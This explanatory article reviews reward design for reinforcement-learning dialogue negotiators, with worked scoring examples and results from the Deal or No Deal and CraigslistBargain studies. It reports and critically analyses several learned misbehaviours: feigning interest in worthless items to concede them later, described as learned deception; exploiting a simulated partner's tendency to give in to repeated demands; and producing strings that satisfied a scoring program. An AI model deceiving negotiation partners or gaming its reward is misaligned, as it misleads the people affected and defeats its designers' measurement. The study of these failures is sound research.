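# Reward design for dialogue negotiators trained by reinforcement learning

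## What is a learned dialogue negotiator, and where does the reward enter?

A dialogue negotiator is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language. It reads the other side's messages and replies in sentences until the negotiation ends, with or without a deal. A learned negotiator gets its behaviour from data and practice, whereas older systems mostly chose from a menu of moves or canned replies. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory trained a neural network on several thousand typed negotiations between people, then had it practise against a copy of itself, with a score after every practice conversation. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) called this two-stage method, training on human text and then in a simulator, the standard one for goal-oriented dialogue agents.

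The reward is the score that guides learning in the practice stage. A program computes it from each conversation, using a formula that the designers choose. Agents rewarded only for their own points bargained hard and lost many deals with people, but it is not obvious how much of that came from the formula and how much from the artificial partner they practised with.

### The two test tasks

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each kind of object, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every object has value to at least one player and some have value to both, so the two cannot both score 10. After ten turns, either player may end the game without agreement, and both then score 0. When one player signals a deal, each separately records the division, and if the records conflict, both also score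 0.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such dialogues from crowd workers, who earned 15 cents per dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues.

In CraigslistBargain, a buyer and a seller negotiate only the price. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 6,682 dialogues by having crowd workers play the two roles, using 1,402 real Craigslist advertisements. Both players know the listing price, and the buyer also has a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of it. Either player can make a formal offer, accept, reject or quit.

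He and colleagues constructed a score for this game, called utility, that is linear in the final price. The buyer gets 1 at the buyer's target, the seller gets 1 at the listing price, and both get 0 halfway between. In one of their dialogues, a used television is listed at 275 dollars and the buyer's target is 192. The midpoint is 233.50, which is 41.50 dollars from either price, so the agreed price of 225 gives the buyer 8.50/41.50, or about 0.2, and the seller about −0.2. The seller also agreed to deliver the television, which is worth something to a buyer, but utility depends only on the price.

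### Scoring one division by hand

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a Deal or No Deal game that shows how the points work. The pool holds two books, one hat and three balls. Alice values each book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. Bob values the books at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. The whole pool is therefore worth 10 points to each of them. They agree that Alice takes the hat and the balls and Bob takes the books, so Alice scores 8 and Bob scores 0.

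Suppose Alice now trades the hat for the two books. She loses 2 points and gains 2, so she still has 8, while Bob goes from 0 to 7. A deal is Pareto-optimal when neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the original deal was not Pareto-optimal. Working through all 24 possible divisions of the pool by hand shows that five are. The table compares some of the divisions.

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Alice | Bob | Sum | Gap | Pareto-optimal |
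|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat, 3 balls | 2 books | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | no |
| 2 books, 3 balls | hat | 8 | 7 | 15 | 1 | yes |
| 1 book, 3 balls | hat, 1 book | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 | no |
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| no deal | no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Pareto optimality is a test for waste, not fairness, so the division that gives Alice everything passes. In CraigslistBargain, every agreed price passes because one side's gain in price is always the other's loss.

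### Imitation, then practice

Training starts with the recorded dialogues. Lewis and colleagues turn each one into two examples, one from each player's side, and train a network to predict every next word from the words so far, the item counts and that player's private values. Another part of the network learns to predict the final division from the finished conversation. The resulting network, the imitation model, writes fluent English, but its designers found it too willing to compromise. This is unsurprising, because it was trained to imitate people without regard to the points it scored.

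The researchers then make two copies of the network. One copy is the simulated partner, and they freeze its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. The other copy is the agent. The two negotiate over a set of items, drawing each word at random from their predicted probabilities, until one produces an end signal. Both then output a division of the items. In this first experiment, the agent's reward is the points it obtained if the divisions match, and 0 otherwise. Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 of these conversations, and Chawla and colleagues later ran nearly 16,000 for each agent they trained.

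After each conversation the agent's parameters move a little, by a policy gradient: a method that makes actions more likely when the reward that followed them was above average, and less likely when it was below. The actions here are words. Lewis and colleagues give each word $x_t$ that the agent wrote a weight

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

and then change the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t} R(x_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, g),$$

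where the sum runs over the agent's own words only. The reward at the end of the conversation is $r$, and $\mu$ is the running average of rewards so far. $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $t$ the position of the word, so $T-t$ is the distance from the end. The discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.95, shrinks the weight of early words. The probability that the agent gave to the word, given the preceding words $x_{<t}$ and its goals $g$ (the item counts and its values), is $p_\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the word becomes more probable, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

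If the average reward is 6 and the agent reaches a deal worth 8, the difference is +2, so the last word gets a weight of 2 and a word twenty places earlier gets 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.7. All of the agent's words become more likely, including the greeting, because the method does not identify which sentence won the deal. If the talks fail, the difference is 0 − 6 = −6. A no-deal payoff of zero therefore acts as a penalty under this update, pushing the probability of the agent's words down three times as hard as the 8-point deal pushed it up.

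The designers' objective enters this procedure through $r$ alone. Replace the formula for $r$ and the same code trains a different negotiator.

Some systems also use the reward while the agent is talking. Lewis and colleagues built a method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the program drafts ten candidate messages, simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each, scores the simulated endings, and sends the message with the highest average score. Rollouts work with the imitation model alone, without any reinforcement learning, or with an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

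### Why the partner stays frozen

When Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, the language moved away from human English, a result the field calls language drift. Two programs that earn points by understanding each other can do so even if no one else understands them. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a study of agents that learn to communicate with people, describes how speakers and listeners who learn at the same time settle on conventions peculiar to the pair. In the Facebook case, drift produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", and newspapers reported that the company had shut the programs down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story, explaining that the researchers had changed the software so that they could read its output.

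Freezing one side removes the co-adaptation, but the agent's language can still decay because the reward contains no term for grammar. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found drift in a translation game whenever policy gradient training used an external reward without further constraints. To limit this decay, Lewis and colleagues inserted one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. He and colleagues instead had their agent learn to choose dialogue acts, which are short codes for the move an utterance makes, such as propose(price=150). A separate component then finds a human sentence to express the chosen act, so the reward changes which moves the agent makes but not how they are worded.

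Some later systems let both sides learn. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had a large language model play Deal or No Deal against a copy of itself, then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average rewards.

### Choosing what to reward

The points in Deal or No Deal measure how well each player did, but the designer still has to choose whose points the agent should work for. Liao and colleagues express this choice by writing the agent's reward as $X + \lambda Y$, where $X$ is its own score, $Y$ is the partner's, and $\lambda$ is a number between −1 and 1. Alice's first two divisions in the table, 8–0 and 8–7, show the effect of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the own-score reward, both are worth 8, so training gives her no reason to prefer either. With $\lambda = 1$, a joint reward, they are worth 8 and 15. With $\lambda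 = -1$, they are worth 8 and 1, so an agent trained on that formula should keep a hat it hardly values to deny it to Bob.

The own-score reward is the oldest of the candidates, and researchers still use it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the reward to the agent's own points divided by half the maximum, or to 0 if there is no deal. For the joint reward, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) adds the two agents' scores in a game modelled on Deal or No Deal, and calls agents trained this way prosocial.

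A fairness reward falls as the gap between the two scores grows. If the reward depends only on this gap, 7–7 in the table earns more than 8–7, although Alice is a point worse off and Bob is no better off. The gap is also zero when the negotiators fail to reach a deal, so a fairness reward needs a separate no-deal payoff. Otherwise, every failed negotiation would count as perfectly fair. He and colleagues set the no-deal payoff at −1 for all the rewards they tried.

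Designers can also reward agreement itself, whatever its terms. *EmoDistill* (2026) gives +2 for a deal and −2 otherwise, combined with credit for the other side's concessions. This credit shrinks as the dialogue goes on. A reward can instead favour longer dialogues. One of He and colleagues' three rewards is the number of utterances, and the other two are utility and fairness.

Potential users want different things from such an agent. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pay talks, where a mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new recruit who cares about relations with the company may want a more flexible one. In the paper's pilot study, ten users chose a style for a Deal or No Deal agent. Four picked styles such as polite or compromising, four picked styles such as stubborn or competitive, and two wanted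 versatility. The sample is very small, but the own-score formula would plainly have suited only some of these users.

### The measures

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a valid deal. The Pareto rate is usually the share of agreed deals that are Pareto-optimal, but *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018) counts a deal as optimal only if both sides also score above zero, which would exclude the division that gives Alice everything. Dialogue length is the number of turns. He et al. also measure human-likeness by asking people who have just chatted with the agent to rate from 1 to 5 whether its behaviour was reasonable for a human. For price negotiations, recent work often reports the share of the surplus one side gets, where the surplus is the gap between the most a buyer can pay and the least a seller can accept. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning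 with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a language-model buyer's deal rate and its share of the surplus in successful deals.

The agent's score needs more care, because there are two ways to average it. The score over agreed dialogues leaves failures out. The score over all dialogues counts each failure at its no-deal value. If $a$ is the agreement rate and $d$ the no-deal value, then

$$\text{score over all} = a \times \text{score over agreed} + (1-a) \times d.$$

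In Deal or No Deal, $d$ is 0, so the score over all dialogues is the agreed score multiplied by the agreement rate. An agent that demands more can raise the agreed score but lower the agreement rate, and its rank then depends on whether the reader compares agreed scores or scores over all dialogues.

In the first experiment, the imitation model with rollouts reached agreement with people in 72.1% of dialogues and averaged 7.1 points in those. The agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts averaged 8.0 points when it reached agreement, but did so in only 57.2% of dialogues. It therefore scored lower over all dialogues, averaging 4.6 points against 5.2. It would have needed to reach agreement in about 65% of dialogues to match the imitation model overall.

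Papers do not always specify whether the average they report includes negotiations that ended without a deal. Chawla and colleagues report averages both with and without walkaways. He and colleagues' average utility for CraigslistBargain appears to cover only agreed deals, since one of their agents closed 31% of its negotiations and still averaged 1.00, the value of a deal at exactly its target price. Judging by the figures, their Deal or No Deal scores include failed negotiations too.

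## What happened when agents were rewarded only for their own score?

Agents trained on the own-score reward easily beat the imitation model but did no better than it overall against people. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent averaged 8.3 points out of 10 against the imitation model. Against people it averaged 4.6, slightly less than the 4.7 scored by the imitation model it started from.

The experiment dates from 2017, long before large language models became the usual tool for this work, and its networks had layers of only 64 to 256 units, so it is a poor guide to what programs can do now. Chawla and colleagues still used its training method in 2023, with the same kind of small network.

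### Four systems, two kinds of opponent

Lewis and colleagues tested the network with and without reinforcement learning (RL) training, and with and without rollouts, the simulated continuations described above, to choose its messages. The four resulting systems were plain imitation, RL alone, rollouts alone, and RL with rollouts.

The designers added rollouts to correct a bias towards accepting offers that came from imitation. There are far fewer ways to say yes than to word a counter-offer, so any single acceptance tends to be more probable than any single counter-offer, and a program that favours probable messages tends to choose it.

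*Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, sketches how a rollout corrects this. In the example, the partner proposes that the program take one book and leave the rest. Accepting is worth 2 points. Refusing and demanding all three hats is worth 9 if the partner gives in and 6 if the partner offers two hats. The average is 7.5, so the program refuses.

In such simulations the program has to write both sides of the conversation. It can do this because the imitation network learned to predict both players' words, although it knows only its own values. For a candidate message $u$, it computes

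$$\hat R(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\; p_\theta(o_s \mid x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the $s$-th simulated dialogue, $o_s$ the division that the network thinks most likely at its end, and $r(o_s)$ the program's points from that division. The probability $p_\theta(o_s \mid x_s)$ marks the score down when the network is unsure what the two sides have agreed, since conflicting records earn both players nothing.

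In separate tests, each system negotiated with the imitation model and with crowd workers over sets of items that were not in the training data. The researchers told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to realise that this was false. The table lists the system's score first and its opponent's second, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| System | Scores against the imitation model | Agreement | Scores against people | Agreement |
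|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Every addition raised the agent's score against the imitation model. RL raised it by 1.7 points, but most of that gain came from the opponent, whose score fell by 1.3. Rollouts raised it by 1.9 while the opponent's score fell by only 0.4, so most of that gain came from better ways of dividing the items.

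When failed negotiations are included, RL alone scored worse against people than plain imitation did, and RL with rollouts scored no better than imitation. Only rollouts without RL improved on it. When RL with rollouts did reach a deal, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for imitation, and 82.4% of its deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2%. But it reached too few deals to raise its overall average above imitation's. The people negotiating with it also did worse, averaging 4.2 points compared with 5.8 against the imitation model, mostly because so many negotiations ended without a deal.

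The paper reports neither the number of dialogues each system had with people nor any margins of error, so scores of 4.6 and 4.7 are best treated as a tie. If each system had held only 100 dialogues, the drop in agreement from 76.5% to 57.2% would still be about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The drop to 67.3% for RL alone would be about one and a half standard errors, which chance produces fairly often. The evidence of lost deals is therefore much stronger for the combined system than for RL alone.

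### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

The paper's introduction claims that, for the first time, dialogue agents trained end to end with RL outperformed the supervised agents (the imitation systems) in negotiations with humans. "End to end" means that a single network handles everything from reading the messages to writing the replies.

The claim is false for the score over all dialogues, which RL lowered both with and without rollouts. It holds for the score over agreed dialogues, which RL raised in both cases, though only from 6.2 to 6.4 without rollouts. It also holds for the share of agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal.

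The claim also holds for the system's score minus the person's, a measure Lewis plotted in his talk that includes failed negotiations. Imitation trailed its human partners by 1.1 points, RL by 0.7 and rollouts by 0.2, while RL with rollouts led by 0.4. This margin is a poor measure of success for an agent meant to earn points. RL alone had a smaller deficit than imitation even though its own score was 0.4 lower, because the person's score was 0.8 lower. An agent that never agreed to anything would get exactly 0, ahead of three of the four systems. In the $X + \lambda Y$ notation introduced earlier, the margin corresponds to $\lambda = -1$, but the designers trained the agent with $\lambda = 0$.

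In the abstract of the conference version, published at EMNLP in September 2017, Lewis and colleagues attribute the dramatic improvement to rollouts, as they did in the preprint's abstract. They do not claim that RL beat imitation. The slides have the published title and give the same scores for negotiations with people, so there is no sign that a later correction supported that claim.

Lewis and colleagues' best agent, RL with rollouts, outscored the people it negotiated with by 4.6 to 4.2. But both sides did worse than people bargaining with each other in the original dataset, who averaged 6.0, and 42.8% of the agent's negotiations with people ended without a valid deal. In their announcement on Facebook's engineering site, Lewis and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the agent's performance "matched that of human negotiators" and described a model that "negotiates until it achieves a successful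 outcome".

### What training changed and what rollouts changed

The table shows the effect of each ingredient in negotiations with people, both with and without the other ingredient. Both comparisons are possible because the experiment has all four combinations.

| Change | Score over all dialogues | Agreement, in percentage points | Score over agreed dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add RL to imitation | −0.4 | −9.2 | +0.2 |
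| Add RL to rollouts | −0.6 | −14.9 | +0.9 |
| Add rollouts to imitation | +0.5 | −4.4 | +0.9 |
| Add rollouts to RL | +0.3 | −10.1 | +1.6 |

Rollouts and RL each reduced the number of deals. With rollouts, better terms more than made up for the lost deals, but with RL they did not, whichever system it was added to. Using the reward formula to choose messages therefore improved results, while using the same formula to train the network made them worse. Lewis and colleagues attributed the lost deals to aggressive tactics, which the simulated partner had not punished as people did.

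RL and rollouts also affected the language differently. One test measured how highly each system ranked the message a person had actually sent among 2,083 candidates. The average rank was nearly the same for imitation (about 522) and RL (518), but worsened to 844 with rollouts and 860 with both. Rollouts therefore moved messages much further from human habits than RL did, yet rollouts alone led to more deals with people than RL alone. The researchers point out that a departure from human messages doesn't necessarily mean worse English, since it can also reflect a different decision about what to ask for.

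RL affected wording somewhat, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a network predicts real human text, from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis listed this drift from human language in his slides as a feature of RL, along with much more aggressive negotiating and sensitivity to training settings. He recommended rollouts as simple and effective on his closing slide, which doesn't mention RL.

### How the agents bargained

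The system that combined RL with rollouts took longer to settle, averaging 7.2 turns with people against 5.3 for plain imitation. The paper's three sample dialogues that show negotiating tactics all come from this system, so readers cannot tell from them whether a given habit came from RL or from rollouts.

The program's most common fault was repeating the same demand every turn in slightly different words. In one of the sample dialogues, the pool held a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 to the program, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The program offered the balls in exchange for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for the book, leaving the rest to the program. The program answered, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", repeating its first demand. The person checked that this meant getting all the balls, then agreed. The program scored 10 and the person 6.

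That stubbornness helped the person, who valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The deal the person had proposed was worth 3 to the person and 4 to the program, and the program's demand was better for both. Holding out is a reasonable tactic when the other side has misjudged what to ask for, but a program's own points don't show whether this has happened.

In another conversation, from Lewis's slides, the program wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times. Its partner asked for two balls and the book, then asked whether the program was reading the messages at all, and ended the talks with "No deal". Lewis describes the negotiating as too aggressive in the slide's heading.

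The training data also contained hard bargaining. Lewis also shows a conversation between two people in which one makes a "final offer", the other threatens to walk away, and they trade remarks about leaving with nothing. Then one of them asks for a smaller share and they close the deal cheerfully. The trained system sometimes compromised too. In one of the paper's examples, it began by demanding all the books and hats, worth 9 points to it, and eventually accepted the hats and a ball, worth 7. The person got the books, worth 6.

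The agents also had a habit of opening a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this came from the recorded dialogues, where messages that begin with agreement usually come at the end and the partner seldom replies with more bargaining. An agent that has learned this pattern could predict that its counter-offer is more likely to succeed if it starts with "I agree". One exchange on the slides shows the irritation such muddles caused. One player offers to give up the book and keep the rest. The other, apparently the agent, replies "OK, so you get the book and I get the rest". The first player's next message begins with "NO" six times.

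The best-known habit is feigning interest in items that have no value to the program, then conceding them. In the paper's example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value to the program, at 5 points each. The program first offered the person only the ball, and the person refused. It then asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The program appeared to compromise by conceding the books, but it scored the maximum of 10 points, while the person scored 6.

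Lewis and colleagues write that they found numerous such cases and that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The program did ask for items that were worth nothing to it, and a person would naturally infer that it valued them. The word "deceive" needs some care, though, because the dialogues don't show whether the network planned the later concession. An opening demand for nearly everything, followed by a retreat, would look the same. The paper doesn't count these cases or compare them with how often the imitation model made similar demands. In the slides, Lewis more cautiously describes the models as "apparently" deliberately deceptive.

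The own-score reward left room for agents to gain from deception, because it counted points won by a misleading request the same as points won by an honest one. The researchers note that a deceptive message would have a low probability under the imitation model, since the people in the data were generally honest, but could still earn a high reward.

### The same reward with a different set of actions

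In the 2017 experiment, each action that RL made more or less likely was a single word. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, kept the game and the own-score reward but changed the actions. Their study also used small networks that predate large language models, but it separates the effect of the reward from the effect of what the agent is allowed to vary.

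Their agent first picks a latent action, an internal code for the whole message, and then a second part of the network turns the code into words. The dialogue acts described earlier do a similar job, but people define those by hand, whereas this network works out its own codes from the recorded dialogues. In the best version for this game, a code has ten slots with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion codes. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $z$ the code and $x$ the message, the probability of choosing a code and then writing a message is

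$$p(z, x \mid c) = p_{\theta_e}(z \mid c)\; p_{\theta_d}(x \mid z).$$

The first factor chooses the move and the second words it. During RL, the update changes only the parameters $\theta_e$ of the first part, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_{\theta_e} \log p_{\theta_e}(z_t \mid c_t)\right],$$

where $t$ now counts the agent's turns instead of its words, and $R_t$ is the reward credited to turn $t$ after subtracting a baseline. The part that writes English stays as imitation left it. The method also has far fewer decisions to credit or blame, since a negotiation has a handful of turns but may have a hundred words.

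All the agents bargained with the same simulated partner, a network trained by imitation. No people took part in the negotiations. The table's last two columns give the number of different messages each agent used across the test games and its perplexity on human text.

| Agent | Reward | Agreement | Different messages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before RL | 3.75 | 59% | 109 | 5.23 |
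| Words, after RL | 7.61 | 86% | 5 | 8.23 |
| Latent actions, before RL | 2.65 | 41% | 58 | 5.35 |
| Latent actions, after RL | 7.27 | 87% | 202 | 6.14 |

The two trained agents earned nearly the same reward and reached agreement about equally often, but they negotiated very differently. The word-level agent used only five different messages in the entire test. Zhao and colleagues found that it had learned to exploit a loophole in the simulated partner, which eventually gave in if the agent insisted on the hat and the ball several times.

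One of their sample dialogues shows this. The agent valued the single hat at 7, the ball at 3 and the four books at nothing, while the partner valued the hat at 6. The partner offered the hat with two books, then the hat with one book. Each time the agent replied, "I need the hat and ball." The partner then said it had to have the hat. The agent gave the same reply a third time and the partner answered "Okay", so the agent scored 10 points and the partner 4.

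Zhao and colleagues conclude that the latent-action agent found real strategies instead of exploiting the loophole. They report that it asked about preferences, varied its offers and insisted on key objects. Its language was certainly more varied, but their two sample dialogues for this agent give less support to the claim about strategy. In both, the agent asks for everything of value to it, meets a refusal or a rival demand, and asks for the same items again in different words. The partner then gives in, and the agent scores 10 and the partner 6. The partner did worse in the sample dialogues with the word-level agent, scoring 2 and 4, but two examples per agent are too few to show a general difference.

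Changing the actions therefore repaired much of the damage to the language without clearly changing the bargaining, as one would expect when the reward was still the agent's own score. The same paper found a similar result for language when it tested an assistant that answers travel enquiries. Both agents reached a success rate of 79%, but the word-level agent learned to produce strings of train numbers and place names that satisfied the scoring program, while the latent-action agent used far more readable English.

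The agreement rates are harder to interpret. Both of Zhao and colleagues' agents reached many more deals after RL than before, but they were negotiating with a partner that yields to repetition. In the 2017 experiment, RL also raised agreement slightly with the simulated partner, from 87.9% to 89.9%, while agreement with people fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. An 87% agreement rate in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have accepted the same demands.

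## What changed when the same agent was rewarded for utility, fairness or length?

Whereas Lewis and colleagues trained their agents on a single reward, He He and colleagues compared three directly. They trained an imitation model further against a frozen partner and changed only the reward, which was the agent's own utility, fairness between the two sides, or the length of the dialogue. In negotiations with people, the agents trained for utility reached agreement 22 to 38% of the time, and those trained for fairness 68 to 79%.

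### The three rewards

Utility in CraigslistBargain is the price-based score described earlier, in which one side's gain is always the other's equal loss. If $u$ is the agent's utility, $u'$ the partner's and $N$ the number of utterances, the rewards for a deal are

$$r_{\text{utility}} = u, \qquad r_{\text{fairness}} = -\,|u-u'|, \qquad r_{\text{length}} = N.$$

A negotiation without agreement earns −1 under all three rewards. He et al. describe fairness only as the difference between the two utilities, but the fairness figures they report are all zero or negative, which implies that the reward is minus that difference. In Deal or No Deal, utility is the agent's points.

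The television deal at 225 dollars is worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. Its fairness is −0.41, and its length is 9 if only the messages before the formal offer count.

The penalty of −1 for failing to reach a deal affects each agent differently. A buyer who pays the full listing price also has a utility of −1, so for a utility agent, ending without a deal is as bad as giving in completely. The same deal has a fairness of −2, so a fairness agent does better by refusing it. In Deal or No Deal, Alice and Bob's 8–7 division has a gap of 1, so it earns a fairness agent no more than a failed negotiation would. A length agent that fails to close a deal loses the credit for every utterance.

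Treating the midpoint as fair is also a convention. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) points out that the CraigslistBargain data do not include the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept, so researchers have to infer both. It follows He and colleagues in setting the buyer's limit at the listing price and the seller's at 70% of it. For the television, those limits are 275 and 192.50 dollars, and splitting the surplus equally gives almost the same price as the midpoint. But if the buyer's target had been 50% of the listing price, the midpoint would have been 206.25 dollars, giving the seller 13.75 dollars of the surplus and the buyer 68.75. The price defined as fair therefore depends on how ambitious the buyer's target is.

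### The agents and the test

He and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with each reward. The word-level agent writes its messages word by word, as the 2017 networks did, while the act-level agent chooses among fewer than ten types of dialogue act. The part that chooses the act receives only the acts made so far as input, so it may not distinguish a polite refusal from an exasperated one.

On CraigslistBargain, each agent was trained for 5,000 dialogues. For the word-level agents on Deal or No Deal, the researchers used Lewis and colleagues' 2017 code, but left out rollouts and the imitation updates mixed into reinforcement learning.

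They then put nine systems online and randomly paired each crowd worker with either a system or another worker. These are the results for CraigslistBargain.

| System | Human-likeness | Utility | Fairness | Agreement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 84% | 14.0 |
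| Acts with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | −0.62 | −1.24 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | −0.79 | −1.58 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 0.89 | −1.78 | 40% | 11.8 |

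For Deal or No Deal, the third column has the system's points first and its partner's second.

| System | Human-likeness | Points | Fairness | Agreement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6 | 5.5 / 5.3 | −0.2 | 78% | 5.8 |
| Imitation, words | 3.8 | 4.7 / 5.0 | −0.3 | 70% | 5.0 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.2 | 5.2 / 5.0 | −0.2 | 67% | 7.0 |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 0 | 72% | 8.0 |
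| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 2.9 / 1.8 | −1.1 | 33% | 10.4 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.3 | −1.0 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Fairness reward, words | 3.2 | 5.7 / 5.9 | −0.2 | 79% | 4.0 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.5 | 4.2 / 5.4 | −1.2 | 77% | 7.6 |
| Length reward, words | 1.6 | 3.4 / 2.9 | −0.5 | 48% | 9.2 |
| Length reward, acts | 2.5 | 2.5 / 3.1 | −0.6 | 54% | 11.0 |

The paper does not report how many chats each system had, and it tests only the human-likeness scores for statistical significance. The largest differences in agreement are still too big to be chance, since the drop from 84% to 22% on CraigslistBargain would be five standard errors even with only 20 chats per system. Smaller differences, such as 5.2 points against 5.7, could easily be noise.

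### Two problems with the averages

The Deal or No Deal points appear to include failed negotiations, but the CraigslistBargain utilities do not. A utility of 1.00 in the first table therefore covers only the minority of negotiations in which the agent reached a deal.

He and colleagues seem to have computed the fairness column from the average utility and not from each deal, because in every row of the first table it equals minus twice the size of that average. Deals that are unfair in opposite directions therefore cancel out. An agent that got everything it wanted as a buyer and gave everything away as a seller would have an average utility of 0 and a perfect fairness score, even though every deal was as lopsided as possible. The true average gap between the two sides can be larger than the reported one but never smaller. In the second table, too, the fairness column is the gap between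 the two sides' average points.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020) later used the same price game in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*. They trained an act-level agent on the same utility reward, with −0.5 for failure, and tested it on simulated opponents. In the results, they measured utility from 0 at the opponent's target to 1 at the agent's own. They measured fairness only in completed deals, from 0 at either target to 1 at the midpoint.

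Against competitive opponents, the agent reached agreement in 42% of dialogues. It averaged 0.18 with failures counted as 0, so its agreed deals averaged about 0.43, close to the midpoint of 0.5. That average would give a fairness score of 0.86, but Yang and colleagues report 0.32, so the individual deals must have been scattered widely on both sides of the midpoint. Against cooperative opponents, the agent reached agreement in 57% of dialogues and got its full target on average.

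### The conduct each reward taught

The act-level utility agent learned to insist on its offer, which frustrated many people. The word-level agent did much the same on CraigslistBargain, almost always opening with "i can pick it up" and then offering its target price. Its negotiations lasted 2.5 turns on average, and 69% of them failed. He and colleagues blame the simulated partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed with a negotiator who would not compromise.

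Both utility agents earned fewer points than the imitation models they started from when negotiating with people on Deal or No Deal. Dividing their points by their agreement rates gives nearly 9 points per deal, but they closed too few deals to match the imitation models.

The word-level agent's 33% agreement rate is also far below the 67.3% that Lewis and colleagues found for reinforcement learning without rollouts, although the two imitation models had similar results. Imitation updates, which He and colleagues left out, may have kept Lewis and colleagues' agent closer to what people would accept. Other differences between the experiments, including the penalty for failure, could have contributed too.

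The act-level length agent prolonged conversations by asking questions and delaying the formal offer. When it was the buyer on CraigslistBargain, 42.4% of its utterances were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models. It tended to wait for its partner to submit the offer, even after the two had agreed on a deal.

In four of the paper's sample chats, a system tries to buy the same fitness tracker, listed at 60 dollars. The word-level imitation model asked for a price of 52 dollars, then accepted 60 as soon as the seller repeated the price and offered delivery. The act-level imitation model offered 36, received a counter-offer of 50 and settled at 49. The act-level length agent asked how old the tracker was and whether it worked, then proposed 36 dollars three times. The seller came down to 50, but the agent formally offered 36 and the talks failed. The word-level length agent kept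 telling the seller that the tracker was in good condition, and when the seller named the full price, it answered, "i can go that low".

The two length agents also reached opposite extremes on average price. The word-level agent had an average utility of −0.79, equivalent to paying about 266 dollars in the television example, while the act-level agent had 0.89, or about 197 dollars. The length reward does not depend on price, so these results must be side effects of how each agent kept the conversation going. The word-level agent repeated generic sentences until the partner submitted a price, while the act-level agent seems often to have repeated its own offer. The act-level agent also lost 60% of its deals, so an agent can bargain hard and drive people away even when it isn't rewarded for its own utility.

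The act-level fairness agent aimed for a price midway between the listing price and the buyer's target. As the buyer it knew both prices, but as the seller it did not know the target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to propose a price. On Deal or No Deal it waited to hear the other side's offer and sometimes changed its own in response, whereas the other agents often insisted on one division. The training program used both sides' private values to compute the reward, but the agent had to infer the other side's values from the conversation.

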